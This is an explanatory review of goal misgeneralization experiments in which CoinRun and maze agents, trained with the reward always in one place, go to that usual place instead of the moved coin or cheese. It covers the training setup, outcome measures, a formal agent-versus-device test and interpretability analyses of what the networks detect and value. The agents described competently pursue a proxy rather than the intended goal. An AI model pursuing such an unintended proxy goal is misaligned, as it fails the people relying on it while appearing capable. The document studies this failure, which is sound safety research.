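# CoinRun and maze agents that go to the usual place of reward instead of the coin or cheese

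## How the agents were trained and tested

CoinRun and Maze are video games in which researchers train agents and then test them on levels the agents have never played. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and must collect a coin. In Maze, a mouse must find a piece of cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with the coin always at the far right of the level and the cheese always in the top-right corner of the maze. They then tested the agents with the coin somewhere along the way and the cheese elsewhere in the maze. The CoinRun agent still dodged enemies and cleared gaps, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. The mouse found its way to the top-right corner, even though the cheese was no longer there.

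The CoinRun agent generally ignores the coin, but the maze agent that researchers have studied most closely still reaches the cheese in most test mazes. During that agent's training, the cheese could be anywhere in a small region near the corner.

Some animals follow a signal of reward even when doing so makes them lose the reward, a behaviour called cue capture. It is unclear whether the term accurately describes a trained network that heads for the place where reward used to be.

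### Reinforcement learning, actor and critic

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, which in these two games is almost always zero. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to more reward more likely. If an agent earns 10 points when it touches a coin beside a wall at the right-hand end of a level, it gets no indication of whether the coin, the wall or the position earned them.

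The agent's policy, or actor, takes an observation and assigns a probability to each possible action. The agent chooses its next action at random according to those probabilities, so two runs through the same level can differ. A second part, the value function or critic, takes the same observation and outputs one number, an estimate of the reward still to come.

That estimate discounts future rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay. For these agents, γ is 0.999. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues chose this value in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the paper that introduced CoinRun, because a very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. A reward of 10 is worth about 9.5 from 50 steps away and about 6.1 from 500, so training mildly favours speed.

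The learning algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It alternates between play and adjustment. The current policy plays for a stretch (256 steps at a time, in many copies of the game at once), and for every step the algorithm computes an advantage, which measures how much better things went than the critic had estimated. The building block is

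δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward on that step, V(s) the critic's estimate before the action and V(s′) its estimate afterwards. Suppose the mouse turns a corner, gets no reward, and the critic's estimate rises from 8 to 8.5. Then δ is about 0.49. A positive number makes that turn more probable the next time a similar observation comes up, and a negative one makes it less probable. The full advantage adds up the δ terms of later steps too, with weights that shrink the further ahead they lie.

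PPO also limits how far one round of adjustment can move the policy. If ρ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and A is its advantage, the algorithm maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds and ε is 0.2 for these agents. Once a good action has become 20% more probable than it was at the start of the round, pushing it higher gains nothing until the next round.

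The critic learns alongside the policy by reducing the squared difference between its estimates and the actual returns. In the CoinRun and maze agents, the actor and the critic are two small outputs on top of one shared network. Schulman and colleagues explain that this arrangement requires a single combined objective to train both. The objective has a term for the policy, a term for the critic's error, and a bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out so that the agent keeps exploring.

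During training, the critic shapes the policy through the advantages and through the layers it shares with the policy. It never picks an action, so deleting its output after training would not change how the agent plays. Evidence that the critic gives a high value to coins or walls therefore does not show that the policy seeks them, and the policy has to be tested separately.

### The two games

Both games belong to Procgen, a suite of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). An algorithm builds each level from a random seed (procedural generation), so the supply of new levels is practically endless. In every Procgen game the agent receives only a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels, with no map, coordinates or text describing the task.

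CoinRun is a platform game in which the character must get past deadly stationary saws, pacing enemies and chasms to reach a coin. The level generator varies the number and type of platform sections, the crates, the obstacles, the artwork and the backgrounds. The image stays centred on the character, so the agent sees only the surrounding part of the level. In the version that Langosco and colleagues used, the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. Touching the coin ends the episode, or attempt at the level.

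In Maze, unlike in CoinRun, the image shows the whole level, including the cheese, so the mouse never has to search for it. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, a standard method for joining points without creating loops, so exactly one shortest path connects any two squares. Mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, and wall fills the rest of the image when the maze is small. The maze's top-right corner therefore has no fixed position on the screen, and a network that goes there has to work out from the image where the maze ends. The mouse starts at the bottom left and can move up, down, left or right or stay put. As in CoinRun, it gets a reward of 10 for reaching the object, which ends the episode.

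Researchers generate many levels because agents memorize small sets of them. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a network on only 100 CoinRun levels, it solved 99% of those levels but 67% of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, it solved about 98% of both. They later found the same problem across the Procgen suite, where some games required as many as 10,000 training levels before agents did equally well on new ones.

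The result with the moved coin is more interesting because the designers built CoinRun to stop agents from getting by on memorized routes. An agent trained on enough levels does learn skills that carry over to new ones. But the generator varied almost everything about a level except where the coin was, so training on different platforms and saws could not distinguish "go to the coin" from "go to the right".

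### The network

Langosco and colleagues used the same architecture for all their Procgen agents, a convolutional network adapted from IMPALA, an earlier reinforcement learning system. They removed the recurrent part, which would carry information from one moment to the next. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, who did most of the research on how the maze networks work internally, report in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) that these networks have 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. Such models are tiny by the standards of current AI systems. Unless Langosco and colleagues specified otherwise, each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took around 30 hours on a single graphics processor.

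The agents have no memory, but Procgen's designers made the standard games playable with little or none, and they found that networks with and without memory did about equally well. Without memory, the policy is a fixed function from one image to a set of action probabilities. If the coin has scrolled out of view behind the character, nothing in the network's input or internal state records that there was a coin.

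A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and computes how strongly each filter responds at each position. One filter's responses form a grid of numbers, called activations. This grid is called a channel, and it roughly maps where some pattern appears. The first layer works on the pixels, and each later layer works on the channels of the layer before it, so later layers can detect patterns more complex than edges and patches of colour. About halfway through, the maze network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations.

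The grids keep the layout of the picture. Sixteen cells span the 25 squares of the game board, so each cell covers about one and a half squares in each direction. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a 2023 post on the same project as the paper by Mini and colleagues, shows that in certain channels, moving the cheese left in the maze also moves the positive activations left. Researchers can therefore look for the cheese's location inside the network as a visible spot on a grid, and can edit that spot by hand.

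### Moving the coin and the cheese

In the main CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the original game, where the coin is at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin placed at random anywhere the character could reach. They also trained other agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels, to find out how much variety it takes to change the behaviour.

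For Maze they did the reverse, altering the game for training and testing on the original, which already puts the cheese anywhere. They trained 15 networks, numbered n = 1 to 15, with the cheese on a random free square in the top-right n × n squares of the maze, called the training region. In the simplest version, n = 1, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. As n grows, the corner becomes a worse guide to where the cheese is.

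Mini and colleagues mainly studied the n = 5 network. Alexander Turner, the alignment researcher who supervised their project and posts as TurnTrout, listed details of its training before the team published any results, so that readers could predict what the network would do. According to this list (TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*), training continued until the reward stopped improving, and by then the mouse reliably got to the cheese. Too little training is therefore a poor explanation for what the network does at test. The network did get some experience of cheese away from the corner, but only in mazes of 5 × 5 squares or smaller, where the training region covers the whole maze.

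The network's parameters are fixed during testing, so an agent that gets no reward for running past a coin doesn't learn from the miss. Without memory, it can't recall the miss later in the episode either. It can make the same mistake in a thousand levels in a row. These tests measure what the agent learned in training. They don't measure how quickly it would correct itself if learning continued. An animal in a conditioning experiment, by contrast, keeps learning throughout.

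### Competent, but at the wrong thing

Agents often fail in unfamiliar conditions, and most such failures are due to incompetence, as when the character falls into a pit or the mouse gets stuck against a wall. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability generalization. Another example would be a mouse that had memorized one route and moved at random when started anywhere else. In what they call goal misgeneralization, by contrast, an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for, as a mouse would if it reached the top-right corner from any starting point, wherever the cheese was. The agent is then pursuing a proxy, which is something that accompanied reward in training but may not accompany it later.

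Two conditions must hold for an agent to go to the usual place of reward instead of the coin or cheese. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that still work when the environment changes, and some proxy must track the reward in training but not after the change. Langosco and colleagues point out that even when both conditions hold, an agent could still learn to pursue the coin.

Saying that an agent has a "goal" here means only that it acts as though it were optimizing for the proxy, whatever the network computes. Several descriptions can fit the same runs. For example, an agent that always ends up at the right-hand end of a level might be moving right or heading for the wall. Goal misgeneralization differs from the more familiar problem of a badly written reward. The reward in these games was correct throughout, with 10 points for the object and none for the place, so the agents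 score poorly when they go to the wrong spot.

The maze experiment comes from a 2019 proposal by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. He imagined training an agent on small mazes with a green arrow marking the end, then putting it in a larger maze with the arrow moved. The agent might fail to navigate at all, go to the end as intended, or navigate skilfully to the arrow. In his proposal, the goal was the end of the maze and the arrow was a proxy for it. Langosco and colleagues instead made an object the goal and its usual place the proxy, and their agents went to the place rather than the object.

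Hubinger also argued that if the experimenter makes two goals indistinguishable in training, nobody should be very surprised when the agent learns the unintended one. I think that objection applies fully to standard CoinRun and the n = 1 maze, where going to the usual place earned full reward every time. It is weaker for the larger training regions. In the n = 5 mazes, a mouse that went only to the corner square would often have missed the cheese, so that network can't have got through training by doing only that.

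## What the CoinRun agent does when the coin is moved

When the coin is moved to the middle of a level, the trained agent still dodges enemies and pits on its way to the right-hand end, though it sometimes runs into the coin by accident (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021, an early version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues). Reaching the end doesn't complete the level, so the attempt continues, up to a limit of 1,000 steps. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues show one level in which the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall. The coin is still on the screen behind it, so the agent's lack of memory can't explain why it doesn't turn back.

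Other teams have seen the same behaviour in their own agents. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained an agent with PPO and saw it jump over the moved coin and carry on to the right. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, used a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. Their agents also typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level, in results averaged over ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes. The behaviour therefore doesn't depend on PPO or on a lack of memory.

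The agent keeps its capabilities when the coin is moved, but they failed when Langosco and colleagues altered the contrast of the images it receives.

### Coins collected by accident

The number of coins the agent collects is a misleading measure of the problem. The agent has to cross the whole level to reach the end, and a coin at a random position often lies on its route. If the agent touches the coin, the episode ends with full reward, whatever the agent was heading for. Researchers call a level distinguishing if pursuing the proxy there earns less than pursuing the true goal. A level with the coin directly in the agent's path isn't distinguishing, even though the coin has moved.

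Armstrong and colleagues tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. They compared it with a baseline that learns nothing, takes no input from the screen, and switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. The baseline got the coin in 55.50% of levels, so the agent's success rate alone doesn't show that it was pursuing coins.

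The gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be due to chance in the choice of levels, since with 50,000 levels the standard error of either figure is only about 0.2 points. But the trained agent and the baseline differ in more than whether they can see the coin. The baseline runs into monsters and lava and gets stuck, while the trained agent has learned to avoid all this, so it survives longer and passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think these skills plausibly account for the whole gap. The comparison can't confirm this, because a small tendency to move towards the coin would produce the same gap. It also shows little about how much agents vary, because testing one trained agent on many levels gives a precise score for that agent but not the score another training run would have produced.

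The remaining 41% of levels can't be read as the rate of goal misgeneralization either, because the agent can miss the coin without reaching the end of the level. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues describe, the coin sits on an edge with monsters behind it, and the standard agent stays on the left and never reaches the coin. It could have taken the coin and ended the level before the monsters mattered, so this too looks like an agent that isn't after coins. Koch and colleagues separate levels in which the agent dies or gets stuck from levels in which it misses the coin and reaches the end, and they count only the latter as pursuing the wrong thing. The two sets of scores are therefore not comparable, and Armstrong and colleagues note that a member of Koch's team confirmed this to them.

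Shah and colleagues ran a fairer control by making the coin invisible, which keeps the agent's skills and removes only its sight of the coin. The agent earned nearly identical rewards, so it gets coins almost entirely by bumping into them on the way to the end. This is the best evidence that the coin barely affects where the agent goes. But the result is an average over many levels, and "nearly identical" leaves room for a small effect.

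Langosco and colleagues also computed how often an agent that ignored the coin would hit it by chance. Their trained agent misgeneralized slightly less often than this baseline predicts. The coin may attract the agent a little. Deaths could also explain the difference if the baseline doesn't account for them, because an agent that dies before it passes the coin is counted as incapable rather than misgeneralizing. The difference is small, but the coin's influence hasn't been ruled out.

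Trinh and colleagues studied the agent's uncertainty instead of its score. They trained a second agent on levels with randomly placed coins and had it take over whenever the first agent seemed uncertain. One measure of uncertainty was whether the probability of the first agent's most likely action fell below a threshold taken from ordinary levels. Over 1,000 levels, the second agent took over mostly at the far right wall and rarely near the misplaced coin. Takeovers at random moments led to more coins than takeovers triggered by uncertainty, presumably because the random ones came early enough to help.

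Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realizes at the wall that there is no coin to find. A simpler explanation is that training never included an end wall without a coin beside it, so the network had no practice choosing an action there. Under either explanation, the coin's absence from its usual place disturbs the agent's choices, and its presence elsewhere has little effect on them.

### Moving right, reaching the end or reaching a wall

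Researchers agree that the agent isn't pursuing the coin, but they describe its learned goal differently. Koch and colleagues write that it has learned to reach the far right end of the level, and elsewhere in the paper they call the proxy "move right". Armstrong and colleagues also describe the goal as going to the right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells the experiment with "go to the end of the level" as the learned goal.

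Moving right and heading for the end of the level are different policies. An agent that moves right favours certain buttons and has no destination, so it would keep going if the level never ended. An agent that heads for the end would stop there, and would go left if the end were on the left. The agent might also be heading for something it can see, the tall wall that stood beside the coin in training, in which case it would go to a similar wall anywhere in the level.

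Researchers can't distinguish the three candidates from behaviour on ordinary levels, because the agent always starts on the left, the end is always on the right, and the wall is always at the end. Moving the coin separates it from all three candidates but leaves them together, and another 50,000 levels of the same kind would not help. To separate the candidates, researchers have to change the level itself, for instance by giving it an end wall that the agent can walk through.

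Scoring agents on the proxy as well as on the true goal has since become useful in maze experiments, but it has the same limit. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the researchers give a mouse one point the first time it reaches the corner and average this score over 256 distinguishing levels. They never use the score in training. A mouse that gets little cheese but many corner points can still navigate, whereas one that scores badly on both may be lost. In CoinRun, Koch and colleagues' count of runs that miss the coin and reach the end serves much the same purpose. But a proxy score shows only that the agent is competent at something, not which description of that something is right. For example, a point for reaching the end and a point for touching the end wall would give the same total on every ordinary level.

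### A formal test of whether an agent pursues something

To say that the CoinRun agent pursues the end of the level, one needs a rule for when a system can be said to have a goal. A falling stone, for example, reliably reaches the ground, but it isn't useful to say that it wants to. Koch and colleagues took their rule from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does.

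Langosco and colleagues later turned this into a calculation, using a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The method compares two ways of predicting a trajectory τ, the record of what a system saw and did. One treats the system as an agent, which chooses actions to reach some goal. The other treats it as a device, which responds to its immediate input by a fixed rule, such as "turn right when facing a wall".

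There are many possible goals and many possible rules, so each side of the comparison is a weighted average, or mixture:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η_agt(R) · p_agt(τ | R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η_dev(d) · p_dev(τ | d)

Here R ranges over reward functions, which stand for possible goals, and d over devices. The weights η are priors, which measure how plausible each goal or rule is before anyone has watched the system. The term p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R would have acted as this one did. To allow for mistakes, the calculation assumes that an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

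Suppose a mouse takes 20 steps through a maze, each the only best step towards one particular square. Averaging (1 − ε)²⁰ over ε gives 1/21. If the prior spreads its weight evenly over 100 squares, the mixture gives the path a probability of roughly 1/2,100, whereas choosing at random among four directions would give it a probability of less than one in a trillion.

Under Definition 2.1 in the paper, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the test environment and if, on average over its test trajectories, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ). The comparison of the two mixtures rules out cases where the policy merely acts aimlessly.

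Having decided that a system is better described as an agent, one can ask which goal it has. Bayes' rule gives a posterior over reward functions, the updated weight on each goal:

p(R | τ) = η_agt(R) · p_agt(τ | R) / p_agt(τ)

If "reach the end" and "reach the wall" lead to the same actions at every step in ordinary CoinRun levels, then p_agt(τ | R) is the same for both. Observing more runs on these levels doesn't change their relative posterior weights, so an observer who favours one over the other does so because of the prior.

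Shah and colleagues' stricter definition of goal misgeneralization also requires that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test environment, meaning that a little further tuning would be enough to make it do so. Otherwise, they would call it a capability failure. The CoinRun agent probably meets this requirement when the coin is ahead of it, because running and jumping to a coin in mid-level takes the skills it already uses to reach one at the end. It is less certain to meet the requirement when it has to go back for a coin it has passed, since the coin was never behind it in training.

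### The gridworld check

Langosco and colleagues tried the calculation in a gridworld, a simple maze-like board of 20 × 20 squares. They didn't use trained networks. They scripted four kinds of path to imitate what a policy might do after training with the goal in one fixed place:

- In the ordinary case, the path takes the shortest route to the goal, which is where it was in training.
- To imitate goal misgeneralization, the goal moves but the path still takes the shortest route to its old place.
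- To imitate a failure of capability, the path starts somewhere new and wanders at random for up to 50 steps. If it happens to cross the one memorized route, it follows that route to the goal.
- To imitate a robust policy, the goal moves and the path takes the shortest route to it.

For each kind they report negative log-likelihoods, −ln p, under both mixtures. A lower number means a better prediction.

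| Scripted path | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The relevant comparison is within each row, because longer paths are less probable under any description. For the misgeneralizing path, the difference is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9, so the agent mixture makes the path e^15.9, or about eight million, times more probable. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the system is almost certainly an agent. The path also receives no reward when the goal is elsewhere, so it meets both conditions of the definition.

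For the incompetent path, the device mixture's negative log-likelihood is lower by 3. That would put the probability of an agent at 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05, which is consistent with the reported 0.0674 given rounding. The system is classified as a device only by default, since the best device rules predict its wandering no better than guessing does. Guessing among four directions for 50 steps gives a negative log-likelihood of 50 × ln 4, or about 69. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for a system moving at random for 100 steps, with 141.6 for devices and 144.1 for agents.

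The check shows that the formula classifies clear cases correctly. How it would classify a CoinRun agent is less clear, because that depends on what a device can express. In this gridworld, a device's only input is the kind of square it is facing in the direction of its last move. It has no information about its position, so it can hardly represent a route with many turns to a fixed square, but it can represent simple habits. In the original experiments by Orseau and colleagues, a system that ran in circles for 25 steps scored 18.0 as a device and 37.5 as an agent, and a system that followed walls was also classified as a device.

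"Move right" is nearly such a habit. For a system that moves right 20 times along an empty corridor to the last square, Orseau and colleagues' formula for devices gives the rule "keep going right while the way is clear" a score of about 7.5. The agent mixture from the earlier example, with 100 possible squares, scores about 7.7, which is nearly the same. If the CoinRun agent only moves right and jumps when something is in the way, the formal test might therefore classify it as a device, and its failure would no longer fit Definition 2.1. Its timing around moving enemies would be evidence against a very simple rule, but how strong that evidence is depends on which rules one allows.

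Langosco and colleagues never computed the test for CoinRun. They acknowledge that choosing a useful prior over objectives is generally hard, and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments. Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that Orseau and colleagues had also worked only with small gridworlds. People who say that the CoinRun agent pursues the end of the level are relying on videos, counts of outcomes and the comparison with an invisible coin.

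MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) later proposed a measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that would not easily fill the gap. It scores a system by how much better one can predict its actions by assuming it optimizes a given goal than by guessing at random. When they tested the measure on a board of 4 × 10 squares, they found that even perfect play gave less evidence of aiming for the target as the target grew. The coin is an easy target in this sense, because more than half of all blind runs hit it. The score could still be misleading, because an agent running right acts as a coin-seeker would as long as the coin lies ahead. MacDermott and colleagues recognize that a spurious goal can predict behaviour well on one set of levels, and suggest that researchers might expose it by changing the environment and seeing which goal still predicts what the system does.

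## What the CoinRun network detects and values

Before anyone moved the coin, Jacob Hilton and colleagues found a part of a CoinRun network that responds to coins, which they described in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). A visible coin generally contributed to a higher estimate of future reward. However, the same network runs past a coin in the middle of a level, so these findings don't show that the agent was after coins.

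Hilton and colleagues trained their agent with PPO and without memory, like most of the agents described so far. Training lasted about 2 billion steps, ten times as long as for Langosco and colleagues' agent, and the agent failed only about 1 in 200 ordinary levels. Its network had 5 convolutional layers instead of the 15 in a standard network of this type, which concentrated the recognizable object detectors in a single layer. The agent played the original CoinRun, which paints two small squares in the top-left corner of the image. Their shades show how fast the character is moving horizontally and vertically. The later Procgen version doesn't have these squares.

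### How attribution finds features

The coin is the only reward in CoinRun, so the critic's output is effectively a discounted probability that the agent will finish the level. Hilton and colleagues wanted to know what in an image raises or lowers this output. They split the network at its third convolutional layer and wrote the output as V(x) = F(A(x)), where A(x) is that layer's activations on an image x and F is the rest of the network up to the value output.

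A simple form of attribution multiplies each activation by its gradient, which is how much the output would change if the activation rose slightly. This can go wrong when an effect levels off. Suppose a detector adds to the value as its activation rises from 0 to 1 and adds nothing after that. At an activation of 2 the gradient is zero, so the detector gets no credit, even though the value would fall without it. Hilton and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients, which turns the whole layer up from zero and averages the gradient along the way:

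attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

Here α runs from 0, where the layer's activations are all zero, to 1, where they have their actual values, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. The method credits the detector with 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is what it contributed. The entries always add up to V(x) − F(0), the difference between the value estimate with the layer's actual activations and the estimate with them set to zero. The method therefore divides this whole difference among the layer's positions and channels.

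The attributions cover 32 channels with a grid of positions for each, which is still too many numbers to read. Hilton and colleagues computed attributions for a few thousand frames of play and put them in a matrix, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. They then applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large matrix as the product of two smaller ones with no negative entries. One of these contains a handful of directions, each a fixed mixture of channels, and the other gives the strength of each direction at each position. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers first separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows. Most of the directions were close to single channels.

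Hilton and colleagues labelled each direction by hand after looking at the image patches where it was strongest. They also tried generating images that would activate a direction as much as possible, a common technique for image classifiers, but got only clouds of colour. The label "coin" therefore means that the patches where a direction was strongest, taken from ordinary play, contain coins.

### Coins, walls and a false coin

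Hilton and colleagues reduced the attributions to four directions, which they labelled as buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. They also factorized the activations themselves into 16 directions. These included a coin feature, separate features for short and long left-facing walls, and several for the ends of platforms and the edges of boxes. The long walls matter because one stands at the end of every ordinary level, where the coin is.

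The coin feature responds to coins, but it also responds strongly to the horizontal speed square when it is white, which means the agent is moving right at full speed. In ordinary play, the agent is always in the centre of the image and the coin is always ahead, so a coin never appears in the left half. The examples used to label the feature therefore can't show how it responds to a coin that the agent has passed.

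Hilton and colleagues also searched for frames where the advantage was unusually high or low, since these often indicate a mistake by the critic. In one such frame, the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the coin detector responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall. So a coin-like pattern can raise the critic's estimate when there is no coin, but we can't tell from one frame whether this shape would have done so away from a wall. The error was too brief to affect what the agent did.

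Coins and end walls appear together so reliably that the network could divide the credit between them in many ways. Hilton and colleagues gave an example in which the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. A network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. All three networks would give identical estimates on ordinary levels, but a coin alone in mid-level would raise the estimate by 1 point in the first network, by 3 in the second and not at all in the third.

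### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

To check that the features did what their labels suggested, Hilton and colleagues removed some of them. If v is a feature's direction, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

deletes whatever part of an activation lies along v and keeps the rest. They built this matrix into the weights of the next layer, so that later layers no longer received the feature. They then ran each edited network on 10,000 levels and counted the failures by what the agent had hit.

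| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits had large effects, mostly on the intended objects. The second edit also raised failures from enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised failures to 32.20%, and the buzzsaw edit produced only about 39% of that increase. Hilton and colleagues repeated the edit, which raised this share to around 50% at most before it damaged the agent's other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

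The edited layer feeds both the actor and the critic, and the agent ran into buzzsaws it would otherwise have avoided, so the buzzsaw feature affects the agent's actions as well as its value estimates. Hilton and colleagues didn't blind the agent to coins. On ordinary levels, doing so would probably have revealed little, because an agent that keeps running right reaches the coin whether or not it detects it.

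### The same network with the coin moved

The researchers who first moved the coin also ran Hilton's published network on their altered levels. Like their own agents, it ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end unless it ran into the coin by accident. This rules out the simple explanation that the two findings differ because only one team happened to train a coin-seeking agent.

The researchers then repeated the feature analysis on levels with moved coins. The coin mostly lost its positive attribution. A single feature had picked out coins on ordinary levels, but several features now had coins among their strongest examples, some mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. None seemed to detect the coin independently of its surroundings. The researchers considered this somewhat inconclusive, since the network was still sensitive to the coin in some way. The evidence was clearer when they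 plotted the critic's output over one complete run. The value estimate may have changed in response to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the far right wall.

A coin detector that depends on context would fit the diversity hypothesis, Hilton and colleagues' earlier proposal that recognizable features tend to arise only where training is varied enough. When they trained networks on 100 levels, two researchers judged 4% to 53% of the features interpretable, depending on the run and the judge. With 100,000 levels, they judged 70% to 96% interpretable. In training, the buzzsaws' positions vary between levels and the coin's doesn't, so one might expect a buzzsaw detector that works in most places and a coin detector tied to the end of the level. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis highly unproven, though, and the judges could partly guess which networks had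 trained on few levels.

### Hilton's objections

Hilton replied to the rerun in a comment, saying he had no doubt that the agent is best described as trying to get to the end of the level. His objections were to the analysis of the network's features.

The rerun had mixed two versions of the game. The network learned on the original CoinRun, but the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the speed squares. The images therefore differed from the training images in more than the coin's position. This could especially affect the coin feature, which also responds to one of the missing squares. Hilton pointed out that weights and interfaces were available for both versions, so the researchers could measure the mismatch's effect.

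They had also used the moved-coin levels both to select the feature directions and to compute the attributions. Factorization keeps only the few directions that account for most of the attribution. If the coin's attribution weakened without disappearing, the coin direction could be dropped and seem to have no effect. Hilton suggested selecting the directions on ordinary levels and then measuring attribution along them on the moved-coin levels.

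If the coin direction does lose attribution, there are two possible reasons. The bottom of the network, which turns pixels into features, may activate the coin feature less when the coin is out of its usual setting. The network would then have something closer to a detector for coins beside walls. Or the feature may be as active as before, while the top of the network, which turns features into a value, gives it less weight. In that case the network would still detect the moved coin but not treat it as a sign of reward. Hilton expected a mixture of the two. One could test this by comparing the feature's activations on matched images, with the coin at the end of the level and in the middle.

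Hilton also warned that a feature's strongest examples can be misleading, because a feature that gives only a small weight to coins may still have a coin in most of them. He had seen something similar in his own network, where a feature labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" had buzzsaws in all its top examples but often responded to platforms without buzzsaws. Coins in the top examples of several features therefore don't prove that coin detection had spread across all of them.

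The 2022 version of the moved-coin paper doesn't report a rerun on the matching version of the game, a test with directions fixed in advance, or a comparison of the bottom and top of the network. These explanations remain untested, so it is unclear whether the coin detector itself fails when the coin moves. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpreting neural networks, includes the harder task of using Hilton's techniques to predict CoinRun's misgeneralization. A successful prediction would be stronger evidence than an explanation found after watching the agent fail.

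### What the critic values

Koch and colleagues, the team that moved the coin, took a more direct approach in the 2022 version of their paper. They compared the critic's average output on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. It was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

This comparison avoids most of Hilton's objections, because it doesn't require anyone to select directions, label features or divide credit between them. The paper's agents were also trained and tested on versions of Procgen's game, so the speed squares aren't an issue. This critic looks most like the network in the earlier example that adds nothing for the coin and 2 points for the end of the level.

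The result is an average, so the coin could raise the value in some images and lower it in others. A small effect could also go undetected. In Hilton's network, the false coin added only 3 percentage points, and an estimate at 95% can't rise by more than 5 points. When Koch and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected the value, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they accept that the coin might matter somewhat too. Such maps are weak evidence by themselves. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites earlier work by Atrey and colleagues, who argued that such maps can't explain an agent's behaviour without experiments that change the input. Comparing images with and without a coin is closer to what they asked for, although it tests the critic and not the behaviour.

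The coin can have positive attribution in one analysis and no effect in another. The analyses used different networks, which may fully explain the difference. But the two methods can also give different results for a single network, because attribution divides an estimate among the things that are present, while a removal test measures how the estimate changes without one of them. Suppose the value is the smaller of 1 and the sum of a coin signal and a wall signal, and each signal equals 1 at the end of the level. Integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each. If the coin is then removed, the wall signal alone keeps the value at 1, so the removal has no effect.

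### Through the end wall

Koch and colleagues tested whether the agent moves right or heads for the end wall by letting it walk through the wall. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back after passing through. Their agent reached the wall in 114 runs and kept going right in all of them.

In a typical run, the critic's output peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin normally is. The agent then walked away from the state its critic rated highest. Koch and colleagues conclude that the actor's proxy is "move right" and the critic's is "move to the wall", so neither has learned the intended goal.

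The agent walked through such a wall in all 114 runs, so it is unlikely to stop at one more than about 3% of the time. That is strong evidence that the wall is not the actor's destination. It is weaker evidence against the end of the level as the destination, because an agent trying to get as far right as possible would also walk through. A level that ends on the left would test that better. The result also makes a simple habit of pressing right more plausible.

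The training levels help explain the habit. The agent never saw the far side of an end wall. Near the wall, pressing right led to the coin, which ended the episode, so nothing in training taught the agent to stop pressing right when it reached the wall.

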